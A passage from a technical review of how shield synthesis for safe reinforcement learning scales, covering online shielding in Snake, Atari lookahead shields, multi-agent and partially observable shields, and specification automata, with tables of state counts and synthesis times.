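Jansen and colleagues ran all their checks before learning began, including checks for positions that Pac-Man might never reach. In 2022, Könighofer and colleagues instead computed the shield while the game was running, which they call online shielding. They tested it in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Each player steers a snake through a network of corridors and tries to be the first to eat all the apples of its own colour. A player can also win by cutting off the other snake.

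A snake can choose a new direction only at a crossing. While it travels along a corridor, the program builds a model of what could happen at the next crossing and shortly afterwards. The model includes every route the other snake might take in the meantime. The program calculates the risk of each available direction, ideally before the snake arrives. If the other snake chooses a corridor before then, the program can update the result and reuse much of its earlier work.

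A complete model of this game would be very large. A snake's body can bend at every crossing it covers, so the number of possible shapes grows exponentially with its length. The program builds only a local model, and Könighofer and colleagues show that the number of states in it grows at most in proportion to

h · l^(nₐ) · l^(nₑ).

Here h is the horizon, l is the length of the snakes, and nₐ and nₑ are the numbers of decisions that the shielded snake and its opponent can reach within the horizon. Each additional opponent adds another such factor. The expression does not depend on the size of the map, so extending the map beyond the horizon does not make the computation harder.

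The horizon matters much more. Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 shield computations for horizons from 10 to 29 steps and for snakes of length 10 and 15.

| Horizon | Time to compute the shield for one crossing |
|---|---|
| Up to 17 steps | Less than 1 s in every case |
| 20 steps | Less than 1 s on average, about 3 s at worst |
| Close to 30 steps | More than 10 s on average, minutes at worst |

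If the worst case takes about 1 second at 17 steps and 3 seconds at 20, the time triples with every three additional steps. At that rate it would reach about 80 seconds at 29 steps, which agrees with the last row. Snake length had only a slight effect.

Könighofer and colleagues contrast these times with the six hours for the Pac-Man shield, which had a horizon of only 10. But the six hours covered every position in the maze, while each computation in Snake covers a single crossing. If each online computation took 1 second and the program did not store the results, about 20,000 decisions would take the same six hours. Online shielding therefore saves the most time when the agent visits only a small part of a large environment, or when the environment keeps changing.

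The advantage is clearer for long horizons. Könighofer and colleagues estimate that computing a shield in advance for all the crossings and snake positions would take days with a horizon close to 30, because there are thousands of decision states and each needs more than 10 seconds. In a factory where a robot's task takes several minutes, the computation for one state could easily finish during the task.

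With a shield horizon of 15, a simple learning agent never lost a game through a collision during training. Afterwards it won 96 of 100 games with the shield, while an agent that had neither trained nor played with a shield won 54.

The computation has to continue after training, though. In a further experiment, a neural-network agent trained with a shield won 906 of 1,000 games with the shield active and 698 without it. An agent trained without a shield won 870 games on its own. The shielded agent had never experienced the consequences of unsafe actions, so it had not learned to avoid them. Penalising it for each blocked action helped somewhat, but without the shield it still played worse than the agent trained without one.

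In Snake, the limit is thus the horizon that the program can cover between two decisions. Könighofer and colleagues cannot guarantee a maximum computation time, so they recommend the method only where the agent can wait or take another safe action. They also say that it would probably fail in environments where every state requires a decision, because there would be almost no time for the computation and the local models would become too large. Pac-Man comes close to this case, because in the model he has a choice at every turn.

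### Searching ahead in Atari games

Online shielding still needs a formal description of the game. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) presents a shield that works without one. The rules of an Atari game are hidden in its program code, which runs in an emulator, software that imitates the original console. The console has 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of main memory, which can be in 2^1024 different states, or about 10^308. A game can reach only a small fraction of them, but nobody knows in advance which ones. The 2017 shield for Seaquest avoided this problem by using three hand-picked quantities, whereas Giacobbe and colleagues used the emulator itself as the model.

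Before each action, the program simulates the game for a fixed number of steps, H. It first tries the actions the agent would choose, and if these lead to a violation, it goes back and tries others. The shield blocks an action if every H-step sequence starting with it leads to a violation. If this is true of every available action, the agent keeps its original choice.

The program recognises violations from the number of lives left, the score or the colours of certain pixels. Someone still has to write these tests, but this is much easier than describing how the whole game works.

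With n actions, the search may have to examine n^H sequences. Atari games have up to 18 actions, which gives the following worst cases.

| Steps searched | Possible action sequences |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5,832 |
| 5 | 1,889,568 |
| 10 | About 3.6 × 10^12 |

The search usually ends much sooner, because the agent's choices are safe in most situations. The program also stores unsafe sequences from one step to the next. Even so, Giacobbe and colleagues found that the amount of computation grew exponentially with H.

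They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, although the abstract of the published conference version counts 42. Some are easy to satisfy, such as not letting the gun overheat in Assault. Others demand almost perfect play, such as scoring a strike with every throw in Bowling. Without shields, all the agents they tested violated 24 of the 43 properties, and only 4 held for every agent.

Searching three steps ahead was enough to prevent all the violations that Giacobbe and colleagues considered simple. For many other properties, even five steps made no difference. They tested the five-step shield with two widely used learning algorithms, DQN and IQN, and ran each game 30 times from slightly different starting points. In every run, with and without the shield, the DQN agent violated 26 of the properties and the IQN agent violated 21.

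In Bowling, for example, a player who misses all the pins made the mistake when throwing the ball, hundreds of frames earlier. With 18 actions, there are about 10^125 possible sequences of just 100 steps, far more than the 10^50 states of the full Pac-Man game. The difficulty of shielding an Atari game in this way therefore depends much more on how long a mistake takes to cause a violation than on the number of states in the game.

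The method also relies on conditions that are rare outside computer games. The program needs an exact copy of the environment that it can run faster than real time and reset to an earlier point. Atari games are deterministic once they have started, so each action has only one outcome. If outcomes were random, the search would have to follow several for every action, and the number of sequences would grow even faster.

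*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) describes how to account for more distant dangers without a longer search. A neural network called DreamerV2 learns to predict how the game will develop, and the shield uses these predictions instead of the emulator to simulate a limited number of steps. Other networks, called safety critics, estimate the danger beyond the last simulated step. If the shield predicts a violation, a backup policy trained to avoid unsafe states takes over. Because both the simulation and the estimates are learned, the shield can miss a violation, and the theoretical analysis only bounds the probability of predicting one correctly.

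## How fast does the model grow with more vehicles, more robots or hidden information?

A robot on a 9×9 grid can occupy 81 cells, so n robots have 81ⁿ joint positions. If each robot can move in four directions or stay where it is, n robots also have 5ⁿ joint actions, and the backward search may have to examine every joint action in every joint position.

| Robots | Joint positions | Joint actions | Pairs to examine | Time at a million pairs per second |
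|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6,561 | 25 | 164,025 | 0.2 s |
| 3 | 531,441 | 125 | 66 million | 66 s |
| 4 | 43 million | 625 | 27 billion | 7.5 hours |
| 8 | 1.9 × 10^15 | 390,625 | 7.2 × 10^20 | 23 million years |

The speed in the last column is only illustrative, but the growth does not depend on it. Each extra robot multiplies the number of pairs by 81 × 5 = 405, so a computer 400 times faster can handle about one more robot in the same time. Enlarging the grid has a much smaller effect. With two robots, doubling the number of cells only quadruples the number of pairs.

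### One shield for the whole team

A central shield observes every robot and corrects their joint action. It can often choose which robot to correct. For example, two drones on a collision course are safe if either one turns away. *Synthesis of minimum-cost shields for multi-agent systems* (Bharadwaj, Bloem and Dimitrova, 2019) assigns costs to these corrections and synthesizes shields that minimize the cost. *Shield Synthesis for AI* (Könighofer, 2019) explains that the cost can be the number of corrections or can differ between robots. A fair shield also avoids repeatedly correcting the same robot. The case study is a simulated warehouse with drones.

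Fairness requires some memory. A shield that records which of n drones it corrected last may need n + 1 times as many states, counting the case where it has not yet corrected any. For four drones that is a factor of five, which is small compared with the increase from adding another drone.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested central shields on four grid maps where two robots had to reach their targets without colliding. The shields prevented every collision, and synthesis took less than two minutes on a computer with an Intel i5 processor and 16 GB of memory. Synthesis failed with more than two robots. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues attribute this to poor scalability but do not say whether the program ran out of time or memory.

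*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) uses versions of the same maps, again with two robots, and gives the size of its shield. The largest map has 10×23 cells, so two robots have up to 230² = 52,900 joint positions. The abstraction keeps only the position of one robot relative to the other. The horizontal difference there ranges from −22 to 22 and the vertical difference from −9 to 9, which gives 45 × 19 = 855 relative positions. One such shield works on all four maps.

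The synthesis program nevertheless produced a shield with 71,130 states. Many were duplicates or unreachable, and Melcer and colleagues removed them. Each relative position then appeared in only one state, so the final shield should have at most about 855 states. By this estimate, the program built roughly 80 times as many states as the shield needed.

The shield for a second environment, which has two particles with momentum, had 170,348 states. The rules allow at most 21² = 441 relative positions and 5² = 25 relative velocities, or 11,025 combinations, so most of these states were probably redundant too.

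This redundancy, rather than the size of the game itself, may explain why ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not add a third robot. A model based on relative positions would need about 855² = 731,025 states for three robots. With 125 joint actions, it would have about 91 million state-action pairs, which a desktop computer should be able to examine. But both studies used the same synthesis program, Slugs. If its redundant states multiply in the same way, three robots could require 71,130², or about 5 billion, states.

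Small abstractions are also easy to get wrong. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions with subtle but serious bugs before they had an accurate one. Walls can cause errors. Two robots in a line that both move right normally keep the same distance, but if the front one is against a wall, it stays put and the other runs into it. A model that leaves out the walls has to account for such failed moves everywhere, so it may forbid moves that are safe in open space.

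In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019) object that a program synthesizing a shield in advance has to consider every possible behaviour of every agent, and that each agent has to know the state of all the others. Their method instead corrects the agents at run time when it detects a possible violation. As in the Snake experiments, this replaces a large computation beforehand with smaller ones that have to finish in time.

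### Dividing the map

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also divided the map into blocks, each with its own shield. They call this factored shielding. A robot can cross a border only if both the shield it is leaving and the shield it is joining allow it. Otherwise the robot stays where it is, and each shield has to account for that possibility.

The size of each model then depends on how many robots can be in one block at the same time. If a block has c cells and its shield can monitor up to k robots, each robot is either in one of the cells or outside, which gives at most

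(c + 1)ᵏ

combinations. For a 3×3 block and two robots, this is 10² = 100. For a 5×5 block and four robots, it is 26⁴ = 456,976, compared with 400⁴ = 25.6 billion for four robots on an undivided 20×20 grid.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues synthesized shields for four agents using 5×5 blocks, also in under two minutes. The shielded agents never collided in 20,000 training episodes. Without a shield, the agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other.

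More robots spread across a larger map need more blocks, but each block's model stays the same size. The saving shrinks if many robots can gather in one place, because the model of a block that might contain all of them still grows exponentially with the total number of robots. People also have to choose the blocks, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did by hand.

The main weakness of this method is at the borders between blocks. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes robots getting stuck there because each shield lacks information about the neighbouring block and may reject a valid move. It also says that central shielding fails with two agents, but ElSayed-Aly and colleagues succeeded with two and failed only with more.

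Robots with factored shields did take slightly longer than robots with a central shield on all four maps. On the SUNY map, for example, they needed 14.02 steps on average instead of 11.97. On the MIT map, they took only 1.6 extra steps, but the average reward fell from 73.94 to 37.96. Robots lose 1 point for an ordinary step, so the delay cannot explain most of that drop. Hitting walls is a more likely cause, because robots lose 10 points each time.

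### Giving each robot its own shield

Robots that cannot communicate need separate shields, which Melcer and colleagues derive from a central one. Whenever each robot takes an action that its own shield allows, the combined actions must be safe. Each shield must also be able to compute its next state without information about the other robots' actions.

The first condition can rule out safe behaviour. Suppose two robots stand on either side of a free cell, and each can enter it or wait. Three of the four joint actions are safe, because only entering together causes a collision. If both individual shields allowed entering, the robots might enter together. One robot must therefore always wait, which leaves only two of the three safe joint actions.

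Melcer and colleagues measured how much more restrictive separate shields are than a central one. In the grid environment, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the separate shields together allowed 22.07, or about 5 percent fewer. In the particle environment, the average fell from 21.67 to 20.81, or 4 percent. The agents learned about equally well with either type of shield.

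These losses are small partly because two robots on a large map are usually far apart. The loss could be much greater in a crowded space. When n robots surround one free cell, n + 1 joint actions are safe, because either all the robots wait or exactly one enters. Separate shields can allow at most two of these actions, which for eight robots is two out of nine.

This method does not make synthesis easier either. It starts from a finished central shield, so it cannot handle a team too large for one. For the grid, central synthesis took about five minutes, and splitting the result took less than 30 seconds.

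*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a more flexible approach, in which a program searches for several sets of local rules. Each set guarantees the requirement for the whole team, and the agents learn which set earns the most reward. In the example with the free cell, one set could make the left robot wait and another could make the right robot wait.

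Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), use assume-guarantee reasoning to avoid the central shield. Each agent's shield relies on an assumption about the other agents, and their shields guarantee that the assumption holds. A platoon of cars driving in a line shows how much this can save. Suppose each car has 20 possible speeds and each gap between two cars has 50 possible lengths. These numbers are only an illustration. The joint model of n cars has

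20ⁿ × 50ⁿ⁻¹

states, which is 20,000 for two cars and about 2 × 10^28 for ten. If each car's shield considers only that car and the one in front, nine models of 20,000 states are enough for the ten cars.

The difficulty is finding suitable assumptions. Suppose the gap between two cars must never exceed 100 metres and the front car can drive faster than the rear car. No shield for the rear car alone can enforce this limit, because the front car can always pull away. A joint shield can enforce it by slowing the front car. Separate shields work only if the front car's shield guarantees a speed limit, and someone has to discover that the rear car needs this guarantee.

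The table compares the published multi-agent results. The position counts are estimates from the map and block sizes.

| Method | Agents | Size | Synthesis time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | 2, failed with more | Up to 52,900 joint positions | Under 2 min | Model covers the whole team |
| Factored shields, 3×3 blocks | 2 | At most 100 combinations per block | Under 2 min | Delays at borders |
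| Factored shields, 5×5 blocks | 4 | At most 456,976 combinations per block | Under 2 min | Delays at borders |
| Separate shields on a grid (Melcer and colleagues) | 2 | 71,130 states before cleaning up | About 5 min, plus under 30 s to split | 5 percent of allowed joint actions |

### Traffic outside the shield's control

At an intersection, a shield may control only one car and treat the others as part of the environment, allowing for whatever they do. The shield then chooses among only one car's actions, but each added car still multiplies the number of states. If each car has 20 possible distances and 5 possible speeds, it has 100 states, and the controlled car and m others together have 100^(m+1). Two other cars give a million states, and four give 10 billion.

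Checking each of the other cars separately would reduce this to m models of 10,000 states. But as with the Pac-Man ghosts, separate checks can miss a danger that arises only from several cars together.

A traffic-light controller can sometimes use a much smaller model, because it may only need the number of cars waiting on each road. With four roads and 0 to 20 waiting cars on each, there are 21⁴ = 194,481 combinations. An additional car changes one count but does not add another factor to the product. This works only if the requirement concerns queues. For a rule about collisions between individual cars, the model would again have to include their positions.

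### When the agent cannot see the whole state

All these counts assume that the shield observes every robot or car, which is not true when, for example, a truck hides a car. Carr, Jansen and colleagues point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023) that earlier work combining reinforcement learning with formal verification makes the same assumption, including a 2019 study of autonomous driving by Bouton and colleagues.

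Carr, Jansen and colleagues use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation that may fit several states. Their shield keeps track of the belief support, the set of states the agent may be in. If the current support is B, the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new support is

B′ = { s′ : P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0 },

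where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′, and O(z | s′) is the probability of observing z in s′. In words, the new support contains every state that the agent could have reached and that fits what it now observes.

Suppose a robot starts in cell 3 of a corridor with a trap in cell 7. Each move right takes it one cell, or occasionally two, and it can detect only whether its current cell contains a trap. If it moves right once and finds no trap, its support is {4, 5}. Moving right again would be safe from cell 4 but could reach the trap from cell 5, so the shield has to forbid the move even if the robot is actually in cell 4.

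As with the water tank, the shield depends only on what is possible, not on how likely it is. This keeps the number of cases finite, whereas there are infinitely many ways to assign probabilities to the same states.

A model with n states still has up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports, one for each non-empty set of states. A single robot that might be anywhere on a grid of 81 cells has up to 2.4 × 10^24 supports. That is more than a billion times the number of joint positions for eight robots on the same grid when the shield can see them all.

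Carr, Jansen and colleagues also require the agent to eventually reach a target, because a shield that only avoids danger could leave it with no allowed action. Deciding whether a policy can meet both requirements is EXPTIME-complete, so every general algorithm takes exponential time on some models.

In practice, many supports never occur, because the agent's observations rule them out. Carr, Jansen and colleagues computed shields for six small grid tasks on an eight-core computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. They used a satisfiability solver, which searches for a solution to a set of logical constraints. The computation took 2 seconds for the smallest model, which had 37 states, and 167 seconds for the largest, which had 5,976.

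Without a shield, the agent violated the safety requirement in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes. With a shield, it never did.

### Splitting a partially observable model

*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) tested the limits of this approach by comparing one shield computed for the complete model with several shields computed for parts of it. Both methods used the same software and had a time limit of 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours.

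The four tasks take place on square grids. In Obstacle, an agent has to find the exit without stepping on a trap. In Refuel, a rover has to cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy. In Evade, the agent has to reach a door while a faster robot chases it, and in Intercept, it has to catch a robot before that robot escapes. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu divided Obstacle and Refuel into four quadrants. For Evade and Intercept, they used 16 submodels, one for each combination of the agent's and the robot's quadrants.

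| Task and grid width | States in full model | Time for one shield | States per submodel | Time for all sub-shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 | 37 | 1 s | 26 | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 8 | 65 | 18 s | 37 | 5 s |
| Obstacle, 10 | 101 | 598 s | 50 | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 | 401 | Over 28 hours | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 6 | 270 | 6 s | 101 | 6 s |
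| Refuel, 8 | 641 | 109 s | 270 | 24 s |
| Refuel, 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel, 16 | 4,609 | Over 28 hours | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade, 6 | 4,232 | 142 s | 1,833 | 120 s |
| Evade, 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Evade, 10 | 16,391 | Over 28 hours | 7,121 | 1,609 s |
| Evade, 16 | Not obtained in time | Over 28 hours | 14,501 | 9,601 s |
| Intercept, 7 | 4,705 | 116 s | 2,501 | 32 s |
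| Intercept, 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 | 49,235 | Over 28 hours | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

Within each task, doubling the number of states multiplied the time for a single shield by roughly 6 to 20, whereas it would only about double the time for a fully observable game. The increase is still far smaller than the growth of 2ⁿ − 1, the number of possible supports, so the program evidently did not have to deal with most of them.

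The number of states is also a poor guide to which tasks are harder. Obstacle with 257 states took 6,314 seconds, while Refuel with 270 states took 6 seconds, probably because the agent can observe less in Obstacle. It sees only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or somewhere else, so almost all the cells look the same, whereas the rover in Refuel gets noisy readings of its position and battery. If k states look alike, that one observation could correspond to up to 2ᵏ − 1 supports.

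Splitting the model helped in most cases where both methods finished, with speed-ups of up to 11 times, but it did not help with the smallest models. The gain comes from solving several small models instead of one large one. In Refuel, for example, the 6×6 model has 270 states and took 6 seconds. The 8×8 version splits into four submodels of that size, which took 6 seconds each, or 24 seconds in total. Since the submodels are independent, four processors could probably have computed them in about 6 seconds.

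The submodels are larger than a quarter of the full model because they overlap. In Obstacle, the agent can move up to two cells at a time, so each quadrant has to include a border two cells wide. For a grid of width N, the reported submodel sizes match

(N/2 + 2)² + 1.

At N = 6, the border takes up most of the submodel, and splitting reduces the number of states only from 37 to 26. On a very large grid, each submodel would approach a quarter of the size of the full model. A fixed number of submodels therefore only delays the growth.

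With Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu's method, the largest solved model grew from 257 to 401 states in Obstacle, from 1,201 to 4,609 in Refuel and from 9,690 to 49,235 in Intercept. These increases are at most about fivefold, far below the paper's claim of two orders of magnitude over earlier approaches. The size of the largest Evade model is unknown. The smaller Evade models have at most 3.3 states for each pair of positions. At that ratio, a 16×16 grid would have about 214,000 states, 21 times as many as the largest model solved with one shield.

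Sub-shields did cut the running time for Refuel on the 16×16 grid by a factor of at least 116, from more than 100,000 seconds with a single shield to 860 seconds.

Sub-shields can be more restrictive than a single shield. If the agent may be in either of two quadrants, it can take only actions that both quadrants' sub-shields allow. If one allows only left and the other only right, the agent has no allowed action. The main proof shows that allowed actions never lead to an unsafe state, but not that an allowed action always exists. In the experiments, agents with sub-shields had no violations. They succeeded in 75 percent of runs during training, compared with 90 percent for agents with a single shield, and both groups reached 95 percent afterwards.

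### Why 150,000 states can be easier than 401

Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, solve a game with a much larger state count. An attacker tries to take over or destroy computers in a network, and a defender can inspect, isolate and repair them. The network has five computers, each with five possible conditions. Including whose turn it is and the 6 and 4 states of the two specification automata, the product game has

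5⁵ × 2 × 6 × 4 = 150,000

states. In 100,000 of these, the defender has already violated the safety requirement. The backward search took four rounds to reduce the other 50,000 to a winning region of 23,730. Hsain and Almuhammadi describe the computation as effectively instantaneous.

The 401-state Obstacle model ran for more than 28 hours without finishing. The network game differs in that both players see the complete state, so the program never has to consider sets of possible states.

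The network game still grows exponentially, because each additional computer multiplies the number of states by five. Ten computers would give about 469 million states if the automata stayed the same. But when Hsain and Almuhammadi increased the number of links between the computers from 6 to 13, the game still had 150,000 states.

Full observability is a strong assumption in this setting. One of the five conditions is "compromised", which means that the attacker has access and the defender does not know it, but the shield receives this information. If the defender could not tell clean computers from compromised ones, five computers that all looked clean could be in any of 2⁵ = 32 combinations of conditions. That observation could correspond to as many as 2³² − 1 belief supports, or about 4.3 billion.

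## When does the safety specification itself make the game too large?

Most of the growth described so far came from the environment, through extra robots, extra ghosts or hidden information. A complicated safety specification can also make a game very large, even if there is almost no environment to model.

### From a formula to an automaton

A specification automaton must be deterministic, meaning every run so far leads to exactly one state. One way to build it is to treat each state as a list of obligations, or what must still happen for the formula to hold.

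The rule G(¬crash), "never crash", requires the same thing at every step, so its automaton has one safe state and one error state. A rule of this kind adds only one losing state to the product game. The tank's valve rule, however, creates temporary obligations, so its automaton needs a separate state for each stage of the wait.

Formulas that contain "or" are harder because it may be unclear for a while which alternative a run will satisfy. A nondeterministic automaton, which can be in several states at once, handles this easily. The subset construction makes it deterministic by creating one new state for every set of old states the automaton could be in. An automaton with N states can therefore grow to up to 2^N states, the same growth as for belief supports.

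*Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2010) uses a construction by Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi. It produces an automaton that detects bad prefixes, beginnings of runs that no continuation can make safe. The automaton may overlook some bad prefixes, but it detects at least one in every unsafe run. For a formula with n symbols, it has up to 2^n states before the subset construction and therefore up to

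2^(2^n)

states afterwards. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) gives the size of the deterministic automaton as only 2^n, but that is for a symbolic version, which encodes each state as a combination of variables. With 2^n yes-or-no variables, there are 2^(2^n) combinations.

Some short formulas do cause doubly exponential growth in the automaton. Suppose a system announces any number of n-bit codes and then a final code, which must differ from all the earlier ones. A formula can compare the codes bit by bit, so its length grows only moderately with n. But the automaton has to record which of the 2^n possible codes have appeared. For five-bit codes, there are 2^32 possible records, or about 4.3 billion.

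The automata in published shielding experiments are much smaller because their rules require far less memory. The memory a rule needs depends on whether its obligations can overlap. The table compares three rules that all refer to k steps.

| Rule | Safe automaton states | With k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each valve setting lasts at least k steps | 2k | 40 |
| An answer follows every request within k steps | k + 1 | 21 |
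| An answer follows every request exactly k steps later | 2^k | 1,048,576 |

The valve cannot change again while its timer is running, so one timer is enough. Under the second rule, a single answer satisfies all open requests, so only the oldest matters. The third rule requires a record of whether a request arrived in each of the last k steps.

A symbolic automaton for the third rule needs only 20 variables, one for each of those steps. *On the Power of Automata Minimization in Reactive Synthesis* (2020) points out that a symbolic automaton can be exponentially smaller than a list of its states, which may cancel out the growth from the subset construction. In *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017), Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues tested both forms on safety formulas without the operator "until". Listing every state worked well for small formulas, but a version based on binary decision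 diagrams (BDDs), compressed graphs that represent sets of states, performed best overall.

### Many timers at once

Independent timers multiply. If m valves must each hold their settings for k seconds, the number of safe automaton states is

(2k)^m.

Ten valves with the three-second rule have 6^10 = 60,466,176 combinations of valve states. Extending the rule to four seconds gives 8^10, or about 1.07 billion, almost 18 times as many. If all ten valves feed one tank with 100 water levels, the three-second game has about 6 billion states.

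The timers' state counts multiply only because the valves share a tank. If each valve had its own tank, ten separate games of 602 states each would be enough. A long list of requirements need not make the game too large if it splits into groups that do not affect each other.

### Shields built from the specification alone

Early shields for hardware had no environment abstraction, so the size of the game depended entirely on the specification. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues attached these shields to digital circuits whose inner workings the shield cannot observe. The shield reads the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break a rule.

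One example is a traffic light at a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The two lights must never be green at once, and both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches. These two rules need no memory, and the finished shield consists of three logic gates. A third rule requires a phase with both lights red before green passes from one road to the other. The automaton then needs three safe states: highway green, farm road green and both red.

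The game is larger than the automaton because the shield has to return control to the circuit after a correction. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the circuit wrongly turns the highway light green as well. The intended output may have been green for the farm road only, or red for both. The shield tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out. This tracking requires another subset construction, in addition to any used to produce the automaton.

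Bloem and colleagues allow the shield to change the outputs for at most k consecutive steps after an error. For a specification automaton with R states, their game has at most

((k + 1) · 2^R + 1) · 4R

states if the circuit has no rules that it is already known to obey. With R = 12 and k = 1, this is 393,264. With R = 18 and k = 2, it is about 57 million. The worst-case time grows with k².

Tests of the method used rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared data connection. One rule forbids any new access until a locked burst of four transfers has finished. The computer had 8 gigabytes of memory, and the time limit was one hour.

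| Rules enforced | Automaton states | Inputs / outputs | Recovery steps k | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 / 1 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 3 / 3 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 / 3 | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 3 / 6 | 2 | 7.8 s |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 3 / 5 | 2 | 65 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 3 / 4 | 2 | 242 s |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 3 / 7 | None found | Over 1 hour |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 3 / 6 | None found | Over 1 hour |
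| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 3 / 6 | None found | Over 1 hour |

These times depend on more than the number of automaton states. One specification with 12 states took 0.1 seconds, and another with 12 states ran for over an hour. The slower one has seven outputs instead of three, so each step has 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of input and output signals instead of 2^6 = 64. The cases that took more than a second also needed a longer recovery time.

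The three time-outs probably happened because the program was searching for shields that don't exist, not because the specifications were too large. The program starts with k = 1 and raises k whenever no shield exists for the current value. Two years later, members of the same team reported that no value of k works for these three specifications, so the search would never have succeeded. When they required only that the shield recover as soon as the circuit cooperates, synthesis succeeded for all three, even the one with 23 states, in 45, 98 and 432 seconds.

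A second set of experiments shows how much the type of rule matters. Bloem and colleagues took common patterns of requirements and added a time limit to any that only required something to happen eventually.

| Requirement | Time limit in steps | Automaton states | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| p must happen | 256 | 259 | 33 s |
| p must follow q | 256 | 259 | 34 s |
| After q, p must happen before r | 12 | 14 | 5.4 s |
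| After q, p must happen before r | 14 | 16 | 38 s |
| After q, p must happen before r | 16 | 18 | 377 s |

An automaton with 259 states has 2^259 subsets, or about 10^78, yet synthesis took half a minute because very few of those subsets can occur. In the last requirement, each two-step increase in the time limit multiplied the synthesis time, first by 7 and then by 10. At that rate, a limit of 20 steps would take around seven hours. The team later explained that a single error leaves a large set of possible states for some requirements and a small one for others.

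Handling repeated errors takes more computation. The 2015 shield stops minimizing its deviation from the circuit's outputs if a second error occurs during recovery. *Synthesizing Runtime Enforcer of Safety Properties Under Burst Error* (Wu, Zeng and Wang, 2016) removed this restriction by allowing for an error at every step, again with a construction that tracks sets of states. In the original team's version of this extension, the time rose from 242 to 325 seconds for rules 1, 2, 3 and 5 of the bus arbiter, and from 5.4 to 168 seconds for the requirement that p must happen between q and r within 12 steps.

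Shields for reinforcement learning usually avoid this second subset construction. They observe the state that an action leads to, so they do not have to infer the agent's intended action. The size of the game then grows in proportion to the size of the automaton instead of exponentially.

The team's 2017 experiments include a pre-shield that also avoids it. A human operator sends a drone from one waypoint to the next, and the shield removes unsafe waypoints from the operator's choices. The rule that the drone may fly only between connected waypoints needs 16 states. Adding the rule that the drone must return to a landing site within 10 steps once its battery is low raises this to 115. Synthesis for these two rules took 1.6 seconds. The slowest set, with four rules and 100 states, took 12.48 seconds. That time includes building a separate shield for every subset of the rules, which the program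 used to explain its decisions to the operator.

### Replacing counted steps with conditions and clocks

The number of automaton states also depends on how the specification describes numbers and time. In *Shield Synthesis for Real*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) built shields for systems with real-valued signals, including an engine, a car, a group of drones and a water tank. They replaced each numerical condition, such as "the level is below 4", with a yes-or-no variable. They treated time intervals the same way, so the automaton does not need a state for every second.

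The specification automata had between 3 and 23 states, and synthesis took between 0.08 and 1.15 seconds. Combining rules enlarged the shields more than the automata. Two rules for a self-driving car had automata with 6 and 5 states and shields with 19 and 30 states. Combining the two rules gave a 14-state automaton and a 164-state shield.

The water tank needed only 6 automaton states and 0.1 seconds, although the water level is a real number. Wu and colleagues could leave out the water model because their specification already requires water to flow in when the level is below 4 and to stop flowing in when it is above 93. Solving the 602-state game described earlier gives the same two thresholds from the flow rates.

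*It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) uses timed automata, which measure time with real-valued clocks. A timed automaton for the valve needs two locations, open and closed, and a clock that restarts whenever the valve opens or closes. The valve may open or close only when the clock shows at least k seconds. Raising k changes a number in this condition but adds no locations.

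Even with clocks, the game grows as independent timers are added. Ten valves would need ten clocks and 2^10 = 1,024 combinations of locations. The solver groups clock values into zones, sets of values that satisfy the same constraints, and extra clocks can greatly increase the number of zones.

Guaranteeing recovery can make the game much larger here too. After an error, the system's location or clock values may differ from those the shield is tracking. The shield has to follow a separate fault model for each possibility, and covering every possible fault of a given type can require exponentially many models. Each model contains two copies of the specification, one for before the error and one for after it. A specification with two locations therefore gives each model four, and ten models could have 4^10 combinations of locations, or about a million. Bloem and colleagues warn that this may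 make recovery guarantees impractical for large specifications.

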